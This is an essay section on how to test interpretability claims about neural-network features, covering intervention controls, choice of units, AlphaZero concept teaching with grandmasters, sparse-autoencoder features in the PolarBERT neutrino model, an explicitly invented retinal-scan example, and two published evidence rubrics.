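### Controls for an intervention

A changed output has several possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
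|---|---|---|
| Unchanged edit | Runs the whole procedure with z′ equal to z | The procedure itself changes the output |
| Random direction | Makes a change of the same size in a random direction | Any disturbance of that size would have the effect |
| Natural value | Uses a strength that the feature has on another real text | The effect occurs only outside the normal range |
| Off-target measures | Tests abilities and topics that the feature shouldn't affect | The change damages the model generally |
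| Graded doses | Tries several strengths, from very small to large | The effect appears only when the model starts to break down |

Anthropic's 2026 experiments included several of these controls. In one, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Tasks such as classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected, so the removal didn't simply break the model. In another experiment, a similar removal made the models' descriptions of their own experience much more mechanical, but other changes of the same size had little effect.

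Random directions are a fairly weak control, because they are nearly at right angles to everything the network uses and many real directions would have a larger effect. Another feature that is about as active on the same text is a stricter control. If the "lying" feature changes false answers no more than a "formal letter" feature does, there is little reason to call it "lying".

Steering can have side effects that show up only on off-target measures. In 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic amplified and suppressed 29 features related to social bias. Moderate changes left the model's general abilities mostly intact, but larger ones damaged them. Some features also affected kinds of bias that their labels didn't mention. If the researchers hadn't steered at several strengths and run a range of tests, they might have seen only the intended improvement.

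### Choosing what to change

The analogy fails for causal claims, because a researcher can make a change to a neural network that no psychologist could make to a person, repeat it exactly, and compare it with thousands of alternatives. But being able to intervene this way doesn't determine which directions should count as the network's units, so the analogy still holds for that question.

Suppose a network's output rises by 3 for each unit along one direction and by 1 for each unit along a perpendicular direction. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, a unit step changes the output by 2.83 along one new axis and by 1.41 along the other. Steering works along either pair of axes, so its success can't show which pair the network uses, just as Thurstone and Spearman couldn't settle their dispute with the correlations. Functions such as ReLU can treat some axes differently from others. Researchers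 can test for this, but they have to look at how later layers respond, not just whether the output changes.

Anthropic's researchers also had to choose their units, and they used one direction per token. Their method has a "spider" direction because the model's vocabulary contains that word. A model with a different vocabulary would have given a different list of directions, even if it represented animals in much the same way.

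Interventions can still show that a unit is a bad choice. Total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease when different ways of reaching the same total have different effects. A researcher could apply the same test to the "citation" feature that combined separate processes for names, dates and abbreviations. This feature can have the same strength whether more of the signal comes from names or from dates. If later layers respond differently in these cases, the researcher should split the feature. Otherwise, the single feature is enough to predict their response, even if the network computes it from several parts.

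## Assessing a concept that has no human name

Every test of a name requires a description, but some researchers hope to find components that nobody can describe yet, because a network that outperforms people may use concepts that people lack.

Researchers can't confirm a concept that has no human name by comparing it with human categories. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* could make that comparison because it searched for known human chess concepts. It found many of them in AlphaZero's activations, even though AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

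Human labels may cover only part of what a network represents. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent the game in terms that people don't use, or they may hold the human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

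A component that nobody can name could be a new concept or an error of the method. Researchers can't choose new examples of it by meaning, and choosing them by the component's own activity would be circular. They can still check whether the component recurs, whether it predicts anything that wasn't used to find it, and whether changing it has specific effects.

Researchers can also try to teach the unnamed concept. A learner studies examples that the component picks out and then tries new ones. If the learner improves more than someone who studied other examples of equal quality, the component's examples probably share a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words.

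### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used teaching in this way. The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the continuation its search preferred (z⁺) with those along continuations it rejected (z⁻). They looked for a direction v, with most of its entries at zero, that satisfied this condition at every step:

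v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Each direction was a candidate concept, and other positions that met the same condition served as examples of it.

The researchers then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this version on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's positions improved performance on that concept's test positions more than training on random positions did. But it also improved performance on random positions more, so the concept's positions may partly have been better teaching material in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

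Next, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the activations for grandmasters' games and from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept only the directions they could rebuild better from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. This measures novelty only indirectly, because a grandmaster may still know an idea that is more typical of AlphaZero's games. The directions also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have made them easier to rebuild from those games.

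Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. Schut and colleagues tested some of these on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or second round and never said which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

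| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then moved it back to the natural square. That pawn move allowed a later queen sacrifice to work when it would otherwise have lost. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying and two afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common.

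Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-puzzle changes that matches these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, and all the results came from the same four people.

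The bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions as a control, although the student network did. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to look for the kind of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. The result is reasonable evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's examples, but weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

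### Features of a neutrino model

In physics, researchers can compare a feature with measured quantities instead of human categories. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) does this for PolarBERT, a transformer that processes data from the IceCube detector in Antarctica. Sensors in the ice record pulses of light when a neutrino collides with something nearby. PolarBERT condenses each event into 256 numbers and uses them to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

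The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these numbers, using simulated events. They fixed their thresholds in advance and used separate sets of events to find candidate features, to check them and to intervene on them. They tested each candidate in three ways:

- **Association:** Does the feature distinguish one kind of event from another? They measured this by the AUROC, the chance that the feature is stronger on a random event of the right kind than on a random event of the other kind. Guessing scores 0.50.
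- **Selectivity:** Does it still do so in new events, and after matching events on other properties, such as the number of pulses?
- **Causal relevance:** Does removing the feature change the output more than removing features that are active about as often?

The table shows three of the features. "Clean" events contain few pulses of a kind that is often noise.

| Feature | AUROC, new events | AUROC after matching | Seeds in which it passed | Added error in direction when removed |
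|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | 0.91 | 0.79 | 3 of 4 | 0.03° |
| Events dominated by likely noise | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1 of 4 | 0.00° |
| Brightness | 0.53 | 0.52 | None | 11–15° |

The feature for bright, clean events passed the first two tests, but PolarBERT hardly used it to estimate direction. Removing it had about the same effect (0.02°) as removing comparable features. The brightness feature failed as a measure of brightness because, although its average strength rose with brightness, its strength on a single event barely indicated whether that event was bright or dim. Yet PolarBERT's estimates got much worse when this feature was removed, raised or lowered from its normal value. Choosing features by how well they match a known concept would have missed the one that mattered most here.

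Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output to predict the size of PolarBERT's error from the same 256 numbers. This output did depend on the feature for bright, clean events. Removing the feature would raise a predicted error of 10° to about 14°, and the effect appeared with all four seeds. So whether a network "uses" a feature can depend on which output the researcher examines.

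Supervised probes did better than single features wherever the information was spread out. A probe on all 256 numbers separated events with large errors from those with small errors (AUROC 0.925), but no single feature passed the tests for this. No feature passed for the shape of an event either, though probes could partly recover it. A feature for depth in the detector was missing from the final layer but very clear in the second layer (0.99).

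The researchers also found a component with no name. They calculated which direction in the activations most affected the estimated neutrino direction, and the results from two separate sets of events were only 5.6° apart. Changing the activations along such directions changed the estimate, but the main direction did not resemble any validated feature or any probe for a physical quantity.

This component recurs and has effects, and a researcher can establish both without naming it. But it may not be a single concept. It accounted for 98% of the network's total sensitivity but none of the sensitivity in a typical event, because a minority of very sensitive events dominated the total.

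### An invented feature in retinal scans

Suppose a network uses photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, to estimate each patient's risk of a stroke within five years. This network, its feature and all the numbers below are invented.

Researchers train an SAE on the network's activations for patients at Hospital A. They use half of the patients to look for features that are stronger in people who later had a stroke, and pick feature 4,117. In the other half, the feature predicts stroke with an AUROC of 0.68. Eye doctors can't say what the photographs that activate it have in common, and the researchers hope it is a warning sign that medicine has missed. The last column of the table uses the ladder of claims from earlier.

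| Test | Invented result | What the researchers may now claim |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | The same search in 20 untrained networks never gives an AUROC above 0.61 | It summarises a pattern in the data |
| Other seeds | 8 of 10 new SAEs contain a matching feature | It recurs in a repeated analysis |
| Second hospital | The AUROC is 0.64 in 12,000 patients at Hospital B | It recurs in new patients and seems to predict something new, their strokes |
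| Camera type | Comparing only patients photographed with the same camera lowers the AUROC at Hospital A from 0.68 to 0.66 | The same, and the camera explains little of it |
| Type or continuum | The taxometric index is 0.31 | The same, but as a matter of degree and not as a type of patient |
| Gain over simple predictors | Age, sex, blood pressure and smoking give 0.76 at Hospital B, and adding the feature still gives 0.76 | Failed: it recurs, but adds nothing new about strokes |
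| Near misses | It is active on 83% of new photographs that fit a provisional description and on 9% of near misses | It recurs and has a provisional name |
| Ablation with controls | Removing it lowers the average predicted risk from 4.0% to 3.1%, while removing any of 50 equally active features changes it by at most 0.2 points | It has effects when changed |

After the failed test, the researchers can no longer make the claim they cared about most. The 95% interval for the gain in AUROC runs from −0.004 to 0.006, so a useful gain is unlikely. The feature probably reflects damage from age and high blood pressure, which doctors already measure. It could still help in a clinic that has a camera but no patient records, but the researchers would need to test that separately.

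The later tests support other claims, but they don't restore the lost one. After studying more photographs, the doctors propose the description "small arteries that narrow just after a branch". As near misses, they collect photographs of arteries that are narrow along their whole length and of veins that narrow after a branch. The ablation uses photographs on which the feature is active at its ordinary strength, and it preserves the SAE's reconstruction error, so neither an unusually large change to the feature nor a poor reconstruction explains the effect.

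The researchers can now say that the network has a recurring feature for this kind of narrowing, and that the feature raises its estimates of stroke risk. They can't call it a new warning sign. They also can't say that the network itself uses it as a unit, because later layers might respond separately to the narrowing and to the branch.

Failing the camera test would have been worse. If the AUROC had dropped to 0.50 among patients photographed with the same camera, the feature would have predicted strokes only because one camera was used for sicker patients. The ablation could still have given the same result, since a network can base its estimates on camera type.

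### Published rubrics

Two published rubrics grade this kind of evidence. In one, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four kinds of claim about a feature: its description, its value for prediction, its role in the network's mechanism, and its use for controlling behaviour. They list weak, moderate and stronger evidence for each. For a claim about mechanism, for example, a change in behaviour is weak evidence if the experiment lacked adequate controls. A targeted intervention that has the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

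By this standard, the retinal feature has moderate evidence for a role in the mechanism, plus one of the stronger controls. Its evidence on prediction is also fairly strong, because the researchers used a second hospital, checked for confounding by camera and compared the feature with a relevant baseline. That evidence counts against the feature, but the rubric grades only how well researchers have tested a claim. The ladder records which claims survived.

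*Case Study*, a web page, grades SAE features as a class against 27 criteria, grouped under philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. The typical feature clearly passes only one criterion, that researchers state what level of description their claim is about. The overall verdict is "Proposed to Causally suggestive", the lowest part of the scale. The main gaps are that other methods and other training runs may not find the same features, and that researchers rarely rule out other labels.

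That verdict is fair for a feature that someone has only extracted and labelled, but some of the reasons are too sweeping. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared their features with probes and principal components, although the page says that no comparisons across methods exist. One principal component followed much the same mixture of brightness and cleanness. Durmus and colleagues had also measured the side effects of steering for 29 features related to bias, but the page treats these effects as unmeasured.

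Both rubrics are designed mainly for features that already have labels, and neither has a criterion for teaching. A teaching criterion in the style of Lamsiyah and colleagues could grade the evidence by how much learners improve. Improvement after studying a concept's examples would be weak evidence, and greater improvement than after studying random examples would be moderate evidence. An advantage limited to new examples of the same concept would be stronger evidence. By this standard, the results from AlphaZero's student network are moderate evidence, and those from the grandmasters are weak evidence.
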